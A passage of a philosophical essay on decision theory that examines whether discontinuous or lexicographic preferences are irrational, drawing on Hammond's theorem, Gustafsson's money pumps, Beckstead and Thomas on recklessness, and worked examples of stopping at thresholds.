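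Hammond's theorem is that preferences are prerational if and only if they are complete and transitive and satisfy independence and a sure-thing principle. The sure-thing principle is the counterpart of independence for events without given probabilities. For example, when two bets pay the same in dry weather, the agent must prefer whichever she would prefer given that it rains. Hammond's version is strict, and it doesn't let the agent disregard any possible event. He had obtained similar results in 1988 from the assumption that one can explain behaviour in every finite decision tree by its consequences, and the new proof adapts the old ones.

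The woman with circular preferences over pizza illustrates the proof of transitivity. On a menu of all three slices, at least one must not be regrettable. Suppose it is mushroom. Now suppose she chooses in two steps, first between taking onion and going on, and then, if she goes on, between mushroom and pineapple. The same three slices are available, so it must still be possible for her to end up with mushroom. But she prefers pineapple to mushroom, so at the second step mushroom is regrettable and she never takes it. This is a contradiction, and a similar decision tree produces one for each of the other slices.

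Hammond derives independence by putting a chance node before the choice. Someone who prefers a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million will take the million if a coin toss lets her choose. Over the whole tree, her two available outcomes are a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of $5 million. The first must then be the one that is not regrettable, so she has to prefer it to the second.

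No argument from dynamic consistency establishes continuity. Hammond gives the example of an agent comparing lotteries over three outcomes, a, b and c. She prefers whichever lottery has the lower probability of c, and if those probabilities are equal, whichever has the higher probability of a. She would rather have b for certain than a 99.9% chance of a with a 0.1% chance of c, and no improvement in the odds short of certainty would change her mind. Her preferences are lexicographic, but complete and transitive. They also satisfy independence, because mixing two lotteries with the same third one shrinks every difference in probability by the same factor, so it doesn't change which she prefers. She therefore passes Hammond's test. To exclude her and arrive at expected utility, he adds continuity in probabilities as a separate axiom, and his 2025 paper again describes it as additional.

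This bears directly on the question that began the LessWrong thread. In a finite decision tree, an agent with lexicographic preferences over lotteries can always avoid any mistake that she could have foreseen regretting.

The drinker in the model glass example also passes, and she satisfies the added axiom. If the waiter offers her a choice of only 0.9 of a glass, 0.99 of a glass or a full glass, then 0.99 is not regrettable and she can have it.

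### A menu where every option is regrettable

When the wine flows continuously, the menu contains every amount from empty to full. None of them is best, so the drinker always has a more suitable alternative, and every option is regrettable. Hammond requires that his regret function never allow this. In a footnote, he contrasts this requirement with Kierkegaard's remark that you will regret a thing whether you do it or not. He presumes that Kierkegaard had unavoidable feelings in mind, whereas Hammond counts a choice as regrettable only if there was a more suitable alternative.

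Hammond's theorem does not apply to her because it covers only finite menus. Using it against her would require extending the consistency requirement to infinite menus. The requirement cannot plausibly cover all infinite menus, because a drinker with the utility function u(x) = x would then be irrational whenever a restaurant allowed any amount less than a full glass, since no allowed amount is the largest.

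A more moderate extension would require an option without regret on every closed and bounded menu of amounts. An agent whose preferences have a utility function meets this requirement exactly when, for every convergent sequence of better and better amounts, the limit is at least as good as every amount in the sequence. If this condition fails for some sequence, the limit and the later members of the sequence form a closed menu with no best option. If it holds, every closed and bounded menu has a best option, by nearly the same proof as for upper semicontinuous functions.

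The model glass violates the condition at the brim, but the condition is much weaker than continuity. The traveller who needs the exact bus fare satisfies it even though her utility jumps at that amount. It is slightly weaker even than upper semicontinuity, because someone who values every amount below a full glass at 1 and a full glass at 0 also satisfies it.

Hammond's reasoning does not support the extension, however. One would be adding it as a further axiom, as he adds continuity in probabilities. The extension also gives a strange result in the drinker's case. If the restaurant removes the full glass from the menu, the menu is no longer closed, so she no longer violates the requirement by having no best option. Putting the full glass back can hardly make her irrational, since she would never choose it and likes it no better than an empty glass.

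### What money pumps take for granted

A money pump would be stronger evidence against the drinker's preferences than a missing best option. But Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for acyclicity, transitivity and independence all rely on a form of continuity. This premise, Unidimensional Continuity of Preference, is that a strict preference survives some small worsening of the preferred option.

His pump for independence shows how the premise is used. Suppose someone prefers A to B, but also prefers a gamble that gives B with probability p, and otherwise C, to the same gamble with A in place of B. She holds the gamble with B. A trader offers to leave her with it in return for a small payment. If she refuses and the gamble gives her B, he will offer to swap B for A. She knows she would accept the swap, so refusing to pay amounts to choosing the gamble with A. She would rather have the gamble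 with B, even after making a small enough payment, so she pays for something she could have kept for free by refusing both offers. Unidimensional Continuity guarantees that some payment is small enough.

The premise also rules out the pizza customer who escapes exploitation by never paying for the slice she prefers. She might refuse to pay because her utility would fall by a large fixed amount as soon as she paid anything, which is a jump in the value of money at a payment of zero.

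Excluding her may be reasonable, but it assumes a kind of continuity in at least one quantity, so money-pump arguments cannot show without circularity that all jumps are irrational. The assumption is fairly modest, and the drinker satisfies it for amounts of wine that are certain. Hammond's argument for transitivity doesn't need it, because nobody in his decision trees has to pay anything. He instead requires that every finite menu contain an option without regret.

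### Whether foreseeable regret shows irrationality

The fifth premise of the wine-glass argument is that a utility function that leads to foreseeable regret is irrational. This premise is attractive because it judges the drinker by her own standards. Savage's car buyer can see that he has made an error without a theory of rationality. It does not help to object that no such waiter exists. Gustafsson assumes that preferences are irrational in every situation if there is some possible situation where they would force an agent to violate a requirement of rationality. The idea is that being rational should not depend on being lucky enough never to meet the wrong trader or waiter.

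The comparison with pizza strengthens the case. On a menu of three slices, the woman with circular preferences regrets every choice, and we blame her preferences because anyone with an ordinary ranking could choose from the same menu without regret. The drinker also regrets every choice, though anyone with a continuous ranking could find a best amount on her menu, so it seems fair to blame her preferences too.

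Whether the premise is true depends on what she regrets. If she regrets having let the glass fill, her preferences did not force her to do so, as Gustafsson's proof about the Infinite Money Pump shows. Her mistake was in how she chose. (If Arntzenius and colleagues are right about agents who cannot bind themselves, she may not even have made one.)

If she regrets stopping too early, her preferences made that regret unavoidable, since she would have felt it at any other level below the brim. But preferring more money to less makes the same regret unavoidable for the agent in the Infinite Money Pump, which is why Gustafsson does not treat forgoing a benefit as a sign of irrationality.

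The size of the regret matters in the comparison with pizza. Suppose that the pizza customer would pay a penny for each swap. Whichever slice she holds, she would pay at least a penny to have some other slice instead, so no choice can reduce her regret below that. The drinker, however, can make her regret as small as she likes. At £6 a glass, stopping one drop short every evening for a year would cost her 73 pence in total, while letting the glass fill every evening would cost her nearly £2,200.

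A better version of the fifth premise might therefore be that preferences are irrational if, on some menu, every option leaves the agent with more than some fixed amount of regret. By this standard the circular preferences are irrational and the drinker's are not, but it is also irrational always to want more money. Suppose a trader keeps raising his offer by a pound, and the agent gets nothing if she never stops him. Wherever she stops, she could have had at least a pound more. One could restrict the principle to menus on which the agent's utility has an upper bound, and the drinker would then not be irrational as long as she stops a drop short of the brim.

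## When the continuous quantity is a probability

The wine-glass remark appeared in an answer about agents with lexicographic preferences, who consult a second value only when two options tie exactly on the first. For these agents, the quantity that varies smoothly is a probability. Gustafsson's example is a person who will not accept any risk of death, however small, to get a second candy bar.

### The jump at zero risk

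We can write the candy lover's utility as a list of two numbers, the probability that she survives and the number of bars she can expect to eat. One bar with no risk of death is worth (1, 1). Two bars with a risk q of death are worth (1 − q, 2(1 − q)), because she eats nothing if she dies.

| Risk of death | Value of two bars at that risk | Compared with one bar in safety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | (0.99, 1.98) | Worse |
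| 1 in 1,000,000 | (0.999999, 1.999998) | Worse |
| None | (1, 2) | Better |

Both numbers change smoothly as the risk falls, but her preference between the gamble and the single bar reverses at exactly zero. The last column would be the same with a thousand bars on offer instead of two, because for her any positive risk outweighs any amount of candy. When there is no risk, one extra bite is enough to determine her choice.

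Her jump goes in the opposite direction from the drinker's. As the risk shrinks, the gambles keep getting better for her, and the limit, two bars in safety, is better than all of them. In the model glass, the amounts also keep getting better, but the limit is worse. So after a series of small improvements that ends at the limit, the drinker has reason to be sorry and the candy lover has reason to be pleased.

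Her preferences are an example of a more general kind. As *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) explains, Hausner proved in 1954 that an agent who gives up continuity but keeps the other von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms still ranks lotteries by expected utility, except that each utility is a list of numbers and the agent compares the lists lexicographically. Continuity holds in the ordinary case, where each list has a single entry. An argument about lexicographic agents in general therefore covers anyone who violates only the continuity axiom.

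### Why no choice of prizes repairs the stopping game

The stopping game on LessWrong fails to trap a lexicographic agent because its expected value falls from the start, so she stops at once. Better prizes might fix this. To trap her, the game would have to make waiting attractive at every moment before the end and leave her worse off at the end than at some earlier moment.

This is impossible if the expected value at each level varies continuously with time. The following proof, which neither the thread nor Gustafsson gives, needs only the definition of lexicographic preferences.

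Let v₁(t), v₂(t), and so on be the expected values at each level for a player who stops at time t. As in the original game, never stopping counts as stopping at t = 1. Suppose that, of any two times before the end, the later is always better, and choose any time t before the end. From t onwards, v₁ cannot fall before the end, since a fall would make a later time worse than an earlier one. Because v₁ is continuous, v₁(1) is at least as high as v₁(t). If it is higher, the end is better than t, whatever the values at the other levels.

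If v₁(1) equals v₁(t), then v₁ must be constant from t to the end, because it never falls. All these times then tie at the first level, so their ranking depends on the lower levels, starting with v₂. The same reasoning shows that v₂(1) is at least as high as v₂(t), and if those are equal too, we go on to v₃. The levels cannot all be constant from t onwards, because we assumed that later is always better. So the end must be higher than t at the first level where they differ, which makes it better than t. Since t could be any earlier time, the end is better than all of them.

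For example, suppose the amount of candy a machine gives a candy lover rises steadily as she waits, from nothing at the start to two bars at t = 1. The machine also carries a risk of killing her, which falls from 1% at the start to zero at t = ½ and stays there. At every moment she prefers to wait, in the first half because the risk is falling and in the second half because the candy is increasing. She ends with two bars and no risk, and has nothing to regret.

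She also always has a best time to stop, unlike the drinker in the model glass. Since v₁ is continuous on a range that includes both endpoints, it has a maximum, and the times at which it reaches that maximum form a closed set. On that set v₂ also has a maximum, and so on down the list. Any time that remains after every step is best. (If the list is endless, the remaining sets are closed and nested, so some time belongs to all of them.) If the machine is instead safe until t = ½ and slowly becomes dangerous afterwards, v₁ is highest at every time up to ½. Of these times, ½ gives her the most candy, so she stops there with one bar.

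Both proofs also work if each level is only upper semicontinuous, so a designer who wants a trap must make some level drop at the end. One way is to offer a prize that suddenly becomes worse, but this repeats the wine-glass case, and having further levels doesn't make it any worse for the agent.

Another way is to let the prize grow without limit. Suppose that stopping at t gives a 1 − t chance of winning a prize worth (1 + t)/(1 − t). At t = 0.9 this is a 10% chance of 19, worth 1.9, and at t = 0.99 it is a 1% chance of 199, worth 1.99. The expected value is 1 + t at every moment before the end. At the end there is no chance of winning, so the value drops to 0. This is the game the answerer wanted, but it uses only one level, and it works most naturally against an ordinary agent with unbounded utility who satisfies the Archimedean axiom.

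Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, tell a similar story with finitely many steps. God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the expected number of years by 9.99. After 50,000 trades, the person has a less than one in 10²¹ chance of getting 10^50,000 years, and dies that night.

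### Paying for a vanishing chance

Hammond's theorem implies that a lexicographic agent can also avoid every foreseeable mistake in a finite decision tree. To show that her preferences are irrational, one needs an argument that doesn't depend on her doing worse by her own standards. Gustafsson offers one, with a separate decision problem for each way of violating the Archimedean axiom.

The Lexi-Optimist Pump applies to agents who will take any chance of a sufficiently good outcome. An example is a parent whose child has an incurable illness and who cares about money only when it makes no difference to the child. She would rather have £1,000 than not if the child's prospects are the same, but she would give it up for any chance of a cure.

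A trader now offers her a treatment that works with probability q, for a payment of ε. Gustafsson fixes the payment before choosing the probability. The parent prefers having the extra £1,000 to not having it, and Gustafsson assumes that she does so by some margin, so that she also prefers the £1,000 to some smaller sum, say £100. She prefers any chance of a cure to the £1,000, and therefore to the £100. So if she has £100, she will pay it for the treatment, whether it works one time in a thousand or one time in a billion.

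An ordinary parent would also pay for a small chance of a cure, but she would pay less as the chance got smaller. Suppose she values a cure at £10 million and is risk-neutral about money.

| Chance of a cure | Most the ordinary parent would pay | Trader's average takings per cure, at £100 a treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | £10,000 | £100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | £10 | £100 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 1 penny | £100 billion |

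The ordinary parent refuses to pay £100 once the chance falls below one in 100,000, but the lexicographic parent pays it at every probability in the table and would also pay it at lower ones.

The Lexi-Pessimist Pump applies to agents like the candy lover, who will not take any chance of a sufficiently bad outcome. She has two candy bars and a one-in-a-billion risk of death, and a trader offers to remove the risk in return for half a bar. She accepts, because one and a half bars in safety are worth (1, 1.5), which she prefers to any option whose first entry is lower than 1. In all but one case in a billion, she would have lived anyway, so she gives up half a bar for nothing. She would give up the same half bar if the risk were one in a trillion.

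To turn these cases into an argument, Gustafsson needs a principle that forbids such payments. His other money pumps rely on a principle that forbids paying for what one could have kept for free, but neither the parent nor the candy lover violates it, because each gets something in return for her payment. Gustafsson therefore adds the *Principle of Limit Unexploitability*. Under this principle, someone who knows what decision problem she faces does not choose a plan that costs her a fixed amount ε and is arbitrarily likely to gain her nothing, when she could have walked away.

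This is why Gustafsson calls the result only "almost a money-pump argument". The woman who trades pizza slices in a circle is certain to end up a penny poorer with the same slice. The parent will almost certainly end up £100 poorer with the child still ill, but there is a small chance that the child will be cured. Gustafsson admits that the new principle may be less plausible than the old one, although he still finds it compelling.

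The argument also seems close to the axiom it is supposed to support. The parent violates the axiom by being willing to pay the same amount however small the chance becomes. No single sale violates it, since even one in a billion is a definite chance and not an arbitrarily small one. As q approaches zero, buying the treatment gets closer to just losing £100. She prefers every treatment in the sequence to keeping her money, but she does not prefer losing £100 to keeping it. Someone who thinks this pattern is rational already rejects continuity in probabilities, and would have little reason to accept a principle that forbids the pattern. The pumps do make the pattern more vivid by showing that a trader could make a great deal of money from it.

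### The charge of fanaticism

The parent could reply that if a cure is infinitely more important to her than money, £100 is a bargain for any chance of one, and it is misleading to say that the trader exploits her. Gustafsson answers that she should then be willing to pay any finite amount, even everything she owns, to raise the chance of a cure by one in a trillion, which he calls fanatic. But he concedes in a footnote that an infinite difference in preference may justify such behaviour. His argument is then convincing only for agents who have no infinite differences in their preferences, or for whom rationality rules such differences out.

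The wine-glass argument and the usual money pumps appeal to the agent's own standards. Calling the parent a fanatic is a different kind of criticism, because by her standards a poor household with a slightly better chance of a cure is the better prospect, and she would choose it again after thinking it over. The charge expresses disapproval of how much more she cares about the cure than about wealth. Many people would share that disapproval if the improvement in the chance were one in a trillion, though probably fewer would if it were one in a hundred.

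The charge also applies to many agents whose preferences are continuous. Beckstead and Thomas call a theory *reckless* if, for any finite good, however large, and any positive probability, however small, having that probability of some larger finite good is better than having the first good for certain. Expected-value theory is reckless whenever value has no upper bound, even though it satisfies the Archimedean axiom for finite goods. Hayden Wilkinson calls nearly the same condition "fanaticism". Beckstead and Thomas avoid that word because philosophers have used it for several different things, including a preference for any chance of an infinite good over any finite good for certain, which Beckstead and Thomas call *infinity obsession*.

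Infinity obsession does violate the Archimedean axiom, and the parent has a version of it if the cure is infinitely better than money. A reckless agent loses interest in any fixed prize once its probability is low enough, whereas the parent stays interested in the cure unless its probability is zero.

But it is hard to be reckless without also being infinity-obsessed. A reckless agent prefers a one-in-a-trillion chance of some enormous finite number of happy years to a hundred for certain. An infinitely long happy life is better still, so she must also prefer a one-in-a-trillion chance of that to the hundred years. The argument assumes only transitivity, that an infinite life is better than a finite one, and that a prospect is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens. So an agent who respects the axiom for every finite prize may have to violate it when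 the options include an infinite one.

She can avoid this by being *timid*, which Beckstead and Thomas define as sometimes refusing to accept a slightly lower probability of a good, no matter how much larger the good would become or how strictly one understands "slightly". They show that every transitive theory is either timid or reckless. On a theory that is neither, each of a series of trades like the devil's would be an improvement, so by transitivity the last ticket would be better than the first.

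The usual way to be timid is to have a utility function with an upper bound, but this also leads to odd choices. Suppose that 10¹⁰ years of happy life are already very close to the bound. Someone will get 10¹⁰ happy years if a fair coin lands heads and an hour of misery if it lands tails. She could increase the happy years to 10⁸⁰ by accepting one more second of misery on tails. If the extra years add less to her utility than the extra second takes away, she must refuse.

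An agent might instead try to avoid the candy lover's jump at zero by ignoring every probability below some threshold, such as one in 100,000. She would still give up any finite good for a 1.1-in-100,000 chance of a sufficiently large one, and the jump would move to the threshold. Saving 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below the threshold would be no better than saving one life with a probability just above it. Beckstead and Thomas say that near the threshold, lowering the risk of failure becomes infinitely more important than raising the expected value.

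### Where regret arguments do apply

Agents with unbounded utility face a more serious difficulty, which lexicographic agents can escape. Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, describe Lin, who values each extra dollar equally, however many she has. She owns a ticket for the St Petersburg game, in which someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The game pays $2 if this happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. If the game paid nothing when heads first came after the nth toss, it would be worth n dollars to her. The full game is better than every such shortened version, so it is worth more to her than any finite sum, although it can only ever pay a finite sum.

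A stranger offers Lin $100 and a ticket based on a different coin in exchange for her own ticket. Making the swap will cost her $50 in fares. She sets off, but when she reaches the door she learns that the stranger's ticket has paid $16. Her own ticket, whose result she doesn't know, is worth more to her than $116, so she goes home without swapping and is $50 poorer. The same thing would have happened whatever the stranger's ticket had paid, so she would have done better to stay at home.

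Foresight would have saved her here, but not in a second version. The stranger will tell Lin what her ticket has paid, then offer to swap it for the other ticket if she also pays $100. She knows she will accept whatever her ticket has paid, since the amount will be finite. Before the meeting, she would rather keep her own ticket and lose $50 than have the other ticket and lose $100. So she pays $50 to prevent the meeting, although she could have met the stranger and kept her ticket without paying anything.

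Russell and Isaacs trace the problem to the *Countable Sure Thing Principle*, which says that if one option is at least as good as another given each possible answer to some question, it is at least as good overall, even when the question has infinitely many answers. Lin violates this principle because she would swap tickets no matter what she learned about her own, and would refuse to swap no matter what she learned about the other. The principle is compatible with infinite utilities but not with unbounded finite ones.

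Russell (2020), in *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries*, determines exactly which preferences pass a closely related test, the extension of independence to mixtures of infinitely many lotteries. Preferences pass if *bounded* lexicographic utilities can represent them, and only then. The list of utilities may be endless, but its entries must all stay within fixed limits. The candy lover passes if there is a limit to how good candy can be. An agent for whom each of an endless series of prizes is infinitely better than the last does not pass, because she would prefer a lottery with a half chance of the first prize, a quarter chance of the second, and so on, to every prize it could give her.

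So when regret arguments are extended to infinite cases, they count against some agents who satisfy the Archimedean axiom for finite lotteries, and they support none of the objections to the candy lover. Russell thinks that the arguments for the Archimedean axiom are weaker than those for extended independence, and that the axiom may be "merely a technically convenient simplification". Gustafsson later tried to supply the missing argument with his Lexi pumps. But they rely on a principle that the candy lover has no independent reason to accept, so Russell's judgement still seems about right.

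### Treating the agent as a limit

Others in the LessWrong thread tried to show that lexicographic preferences are harmless by relating them to more familiar ideas. One respondent treated them as the limit of the utilities u₁/a + u₂/a² + … as a grows, and compared this to the way physicists use delta functions, which are infinitely narrow spikes, as though they were ordinary functions.

The suggestion works well for finite problems. Suppose an agent with a finite list of values has to rank finitely many lotteries. If two lotteries differ on the first value, that difference outweighs all the others when *a* is large enough. If they tie on the first value, the same is true of the next. The largest *a* that any pair requires is large enough for every pair. A finite decision tree contains finitely many plans, so in any one tree the agent behaves exactly like some ordinary expected-utility maximiser.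 Nobody can therefore lead her into a sure loss there.

But no single a works for every lottery. With a equal to one million, the candy lover's substitute accepts any risk of death below about one in a million for the second bar. A larger a can make her refuse a risk of one in a billion, but she will then accept one in a trillion. *Coordinate-free utility theory* (2025) describes the obstacle geometrically. A function that represented lexicographic preferences would have to give the second value a positive weight infinitely small compared with the weight of the first, and no continuous function of both values can do this.

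Some properties of the ordinary agents are also lost in the limit. Each ordinary agent satisfies the Archimedean axiom, and each satisfies Limit Unexploitability because the amount she will pay for a chance eventually shrinks as the chance does. The lexicographic agent satisfies neither. The respondent was right that lexicographic preferences are consistent with arguments about sure losses, but one has to check this directly, because a limit of preferences that are consistent with those arguments need not be consistent with them itself.

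### Infinitely small probabilities

Another respondent proposed infinitely small probabilities. Let δ be a number above zero but below every ordinary positive number, and let the candy lover's utility be 1 for surviving plus δ for each bar. One bar in safety is then worth 1 + δ, and two bars with a risk q of death are worth (1 − q)(1 + 2δ). These are equal when q = δ/(1 + 2δ), which is also infinitely small. This risk exactly balances the value of the second bar, so the axiom holds in a new form that allows infinitely small probabilities.

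However, her behaviour is the same as before. She refuses every ordinary risk, so a trader whose lottery machine has a billion numbered balls can still sell her safety for half a bar. Infinitely small numbers describe her preferences neatly, but anyone who thought it irrational to pay the trader will still think so.

Infinitely small probabilities remove one discontinuity but introduce others. Among ordinary numbers, 1 is the smallest number that is at least as large as every member of the sequence ½, ¾, ⅞, and so on. If δ is infinitely small, 1 − δ is also larger than every member, and so is 1 − 2δ, and there is no smallest such number. *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability* points out that, for this kind of reason, an infinite sum of such probabilities may not be the least upper bound of its partial sums, which leads to "a certain lack of continuity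 in decision-making". Infinitely small probabilities don't help Lin either. Russell and Isaacs show that no utility, not even an infinite one, could be the value of her ticket, because any outcome is either better than every finite sum, and so better than the ticket, or no better than some finite sum, and so worse than the ticket.

### Whether the second value ever matters

The most practical objection in the thread was that exact ties on the first value hardly ever happen, so the second value will almost never affect a choice. One commenter thought that a lexicographic agent would even want to turn herself into one who considers only the first value.

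This is persuasive as a description of what it would be like to have these preferences. If the candy lover has to walk to the shop for her second bar, she might be run over on the way, so she stays at home. The parent who wants the better paid of two equally safe jobs will find that one involves a slightly longer drive with the child in the car, so the pay no longer affects the choice. People who say they would never risk death for a small pleasure still cross roads to buy candy, so few of them can have the preferences they describe.

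Ties are somewhat more common than the objection suggests, because the probabilities that matter are the agent's own estimates. If two bars on the same shelf differ only in flavour, she may have no evidence that either is more dangerous, and so assign them the same risk. She can then use the second value to choose between them. A careful enough agent might always find some evidence that one is riskier, but looking for it could itself be dangerous.

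In any case, the objection is about usefulness. If ties never occurred, the agent would act like an ordinary expected-utility maximiser who cared only about survival, and such a person satisfies all the axioms. The jump in her preferences would never affect what she did. This makes lexicographic preferences less interesting in practice, but it gives no reason to call them irrational and removes much of the motive for doing so.

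Treating small differences in the first value as ties could give the second value more influence, but this is much worse than leaving the second value with no influence. Suppose the parent ignores any difference in the yearly risk to her child that is smaller than one in a million, and she has three job offers.

| Job | Yearly risk to the child, per million | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | £30,000 |
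| B | 0.6 | £40,000 |
| C | 1.2 | £50,000 |

She prefers B to A and C to B, because in each case she disregards the difference in risk and takes the higher salary. But she prefers A to C, because that difference is too large to disregard. Her preferences are therefore circular, and a trader can exploit her to a certain loss, like the pizza customer. She could avoid the circle by rounding each risk to the nearest whole number per million before comparing, so that A counts as 0 and both B and C count as 1. Her preferences would then be transitive, but a job with a risk of 0.49 per million would count as perfectly safe, and no salary could persuade her to accept a risk of 0.51 instead.

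## Thresholds that cannot be hit or seen exactly

The drinker in the model can stop the waiter at any exact level, and she knows exactly where her utility falls. Real pouring is less exact. If she cannot control the amount perfectly, or does not know where her utility falls, she usually has a best place to stop, even though her utility function still jumps.

### A waiter with an unsteady hand

Suppose the drinker chooses a target m and the waiter pours m plus a random error, which follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Her utility is the same as for the model glass, and an overflowing glass also has utility 0.

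Let a = (1 − m)/σ, which is the distance from the target to the brim measured in standard deviations. Let φ(a) be the height of the standard bell curve at a, and let Φ(a) be the area under it to the left of a, which is the probability that the glass does not fill. If σ is small enough for us to ignore the chance of a negative amount, her expected utility is

V(m) = mΦ(a) − σφ(a).

The second term is a small correction, needed because the pours that stay below the brim fall slightly short of the target on average.

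Now suppose she raises the target by a tiny amount δ. Every pour that stays below the brim is larger by δ, which adds δΦ(a) to her expected utility. But pours that would have ended within δ of the brim now reach it. Their probability is δφ(a)/σ, and each costs her almost a whole unit. The gain and the loss balance when

φ(a)/Φ(a) = σ.

The left side falls steadily towards zero as a increases, so each σ has exactly one solution. Raising the target helps her until it reaches that solution and hurts her beyond it.

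| Standard deviation σ | Best target | Chance of filling the glass | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.831 | 4.5% | 0.784 |
| 0.05 | 0.898 | 2.0% | 0.877 |
| 0.01 | 0.973 | 0.33% | 0.970 |
| 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.03% | 0.996 |

When σ is 0.01, a is about 2.72. For a 150-millilitre glass, the typical error is 1.5 millilitres and the target is about 4 millilitres short of the brim. If she aimed at 0.99 instead, the glass would fill one time in six and her expected utility would be 0.83. If she aimed at the brim, her expected utility would be about 0.50.

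Below the brim, she still prefers more wine to less, so the first premise of the wine-glass argument is still true. But she now chooses a target rather than an exact amount, and a slightly higher target is not always better. Even a drinker who considers only the rate at which her expected utility is changing will now stop in time, because that rate falls to zero at the best target. About once in 300 evenings she will get a full glass and regret the outcome, even though her choice of target was sensible.

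Any error, normal or not, makes expected utility a continuous function of the target if no single value of the error has positive probability. If the error has only a few possible values, expected utility may still be discontinuous. For example, if the waiter always pours exactly 0.01 too much or 0.01 too little, with equal probability, her expected utility is m for every target m below 0.99 and falls to 0.49 at 0.99, so she again has no best target.

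She is better off with a perfectly accurate waiter, even though she then has no best choice. She can tell him to stop at 0.999, which is worth more than the best she can do in any row of the table. A clumsier waiter gives her a best choice but leaves her worse off, which is another reason to doubt that the lack of a best choice reveals a fault in her preferences.

### A threshold in an unknown place

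Now let the waiter be accurate again, but suppose that the drinker does not know where her utility will drop. Perhaps the glass is opaque and she cannot tell how much it holds. She thinks the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If she stops at m before reaching it, she gets m, and otherwise she gets 0. The chance that the threshold lies above m is 1 − m, so stopping at m is worth

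m(1 − m)

on average. This is highest at m = ½, where it is worth ¼. If she could see the threshold, she could always stop just short of it and would get almost ½ on average, so not knowing costs her about half her wine.

She will not want to change this plan while the waiter pours. If the wine has reached 0.3 without crossing the threshold, she knows the threshold is between 0.3 and 1. This divides the value of every remaining stopping point by the same number, 0.7, so ½ is still the best place to stop.

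The general rule is to stop when the chance per unit of hitting the threshold, multiplied by what one would lose there, reaches the gain per unit. This chance is conditional on not having hit the threshold yet. At level x, it is 1/(1 − x) per glass, the loss is x, and the gain is 1, so one should stop at x = ½, where the product x/(1 − x) reaches 1. The rule also gives the best target for the unsteady waiter. The chance per unit that a slightly higher target will fill the glass is φ(a)/(σΦ(a)), and the loss and the gain per unit are both 1.

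A landlord can use the same rule to decide how far to raise the rent. Suppose he thinks the tenant's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from £500 to £1,500 a month, and he will get nothing if she leaves. At £750, another pound has a 1-in-750 chance of costing him £750. The expected loss is £1, which equals the gain, so he should stop there.

The rule can give the wrong answer when the danger is concentrated in one place. Suppose an old glass has a 10% chance of a flaw that will make it break somewhere between 0.3 and 0.32 full, and is otherwise sound. At 0.3, the chance of breaking per unit is 5 and the loss is 0.3, so the expected loss of 1.5 per unit is greater than the gain of 1, and under the rule the drinker should stop. But if she goes on to 0.9, she gets 0.81 on average, which is much better than 0.3. The stopping point given by the rule is better than its neighbours, but it is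 certain to be the best overall only if the expected loss stays above the gain after overtaking it.

Uncertainty about a threshold also smooths upward jumps. Suppose the traveller thinks the bus fare is equally likely to be any amount from £2 to £3. Within that range, each extra 10p raises her chance of getting home by ten percentage points, so the expected value of her coins rises in a straight line. The safe side of an upward jump is above the threshold, so she takes more money than she expects to need, whereas the drinker, who faces a downward jump, stops short of the threshold.

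But some real thresholds are known exactly. A bus company prints its fares, and an examiner may announce that the pass mark is 50. Even if the traveller is only 30% confident that the fare is exactly £2.50, the expected value of her coins still jumps at that amount, by 30% of the value of getting home. Uncertainty removes a jump completely only when no single point has a positive probability of being the threshold.

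### Lumpy goods

Lawyers and economists have to deal with both kinds of threshold when they evaluate public policies. Fennell's book *Slices and Lumps* is mainly about designing policies for goods that people want in lumps, while *The Smooth Value of Lumpy Goods* is about whether such preferences prevent anyone from measuring what a policy is worth. Without utility functions, an analyst has to compare tables of who gets what, which for 1,000 people and 20 goods means 20,000 numbers for every possible result of a policy. Utility functions reduce that to 1,000 numbers, one for each person.

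The essay's example is Teddy, who spends his free time watching half-hour television programmes. He prefers 2 hours of leisure to 1½, because he can watch one more programme, but any amount in between is no better than 1½. In another version, he is bored when he lacks time for another programme, so his utility falls as his leisure increases beyond 1½ hours, then jumps up at 2. None of this is irrational, according to the essay. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms also allow it, as they allow the jump in the model glass.

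The essay does claim that Teddy's preferences must be continuous in probabilities. If he prefers 2 hours to 1½, he should also prefer a gamble that almost certainly gives him 2 hours and otherwise gives him 1. The essay says that refusing the gamble however small the risk "seems irrational". This appeals to an intuition that someone like the candy lover would not share. But the essay's distinction between amounts and probabilities is sound, and its conclusion about amounts directly contradicts that of the wine-glass remark.

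Teddy's preferences give the remark little support in any case. His utility is upper semicontinuous, like the traveller's, so only missing the threshold can disappoint him.

The word "smooth" in the essay's title refers to the scale of value. Suppose 1½ hours is worth 3 to Teddy and 2 hours is worth 4. No amount of leisure is worth 3.5, but a fair coin toss between 1½ and 2 hours is. Every number between the worst and the best is therefore the value of some amount of leisure or some lottery. Most policies have uncertain effects, so analysts often have to evaluate such lotteries. If Teddy plans to be home for 2 hours, but his employer may keep him late by anything up to ten minutes, each extra minute he allows, up to ten, raises his chance of watching the last programme by a tenth.

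Indivisible goods can make utility easier to measure. The essay describes Henry, who cares first about how many children he has and uses money only to break ties. A lexicographic ranking of two divisible goods has no utility function, but Henry's ranking has one because children come in whole numbers. One such function is the number of children plus a quantity that rises with Henry's money but always stays between 0 and 1, so no amount of money makes up for having one child fewer. This function represents his choices when outcomes are certain, but it doesn't preserve his priority under risk, because maximizing its expected value would let him accept a small enough risk to a child in exchange for more money.

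### Aspiration levels

Experiments are needed to find out whether people's utility actually has jumps. Economists call a target an *aspiration level* if someone cares about reaching it as well as about the amount itself. *Aspiration level, probability of success and failure, and expected utility* (2008), by Enrico Diecidue and Jeroen van de Ven, models an agent who considers both the expected utility of a lottery and the overall probabilities of reaching and missing the target. The paper shows that this is equivalent to maximising expected utility with a utility function that jumps at the target.

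Suppose the agent adds a bonus b times the probability of success and subtracts a penalty c times the probability of failure. She would make the same choices if she added b to the utility of every successful outcome and subtracted c from the utility of every failure. Her utility then jumps by b + c at the target.

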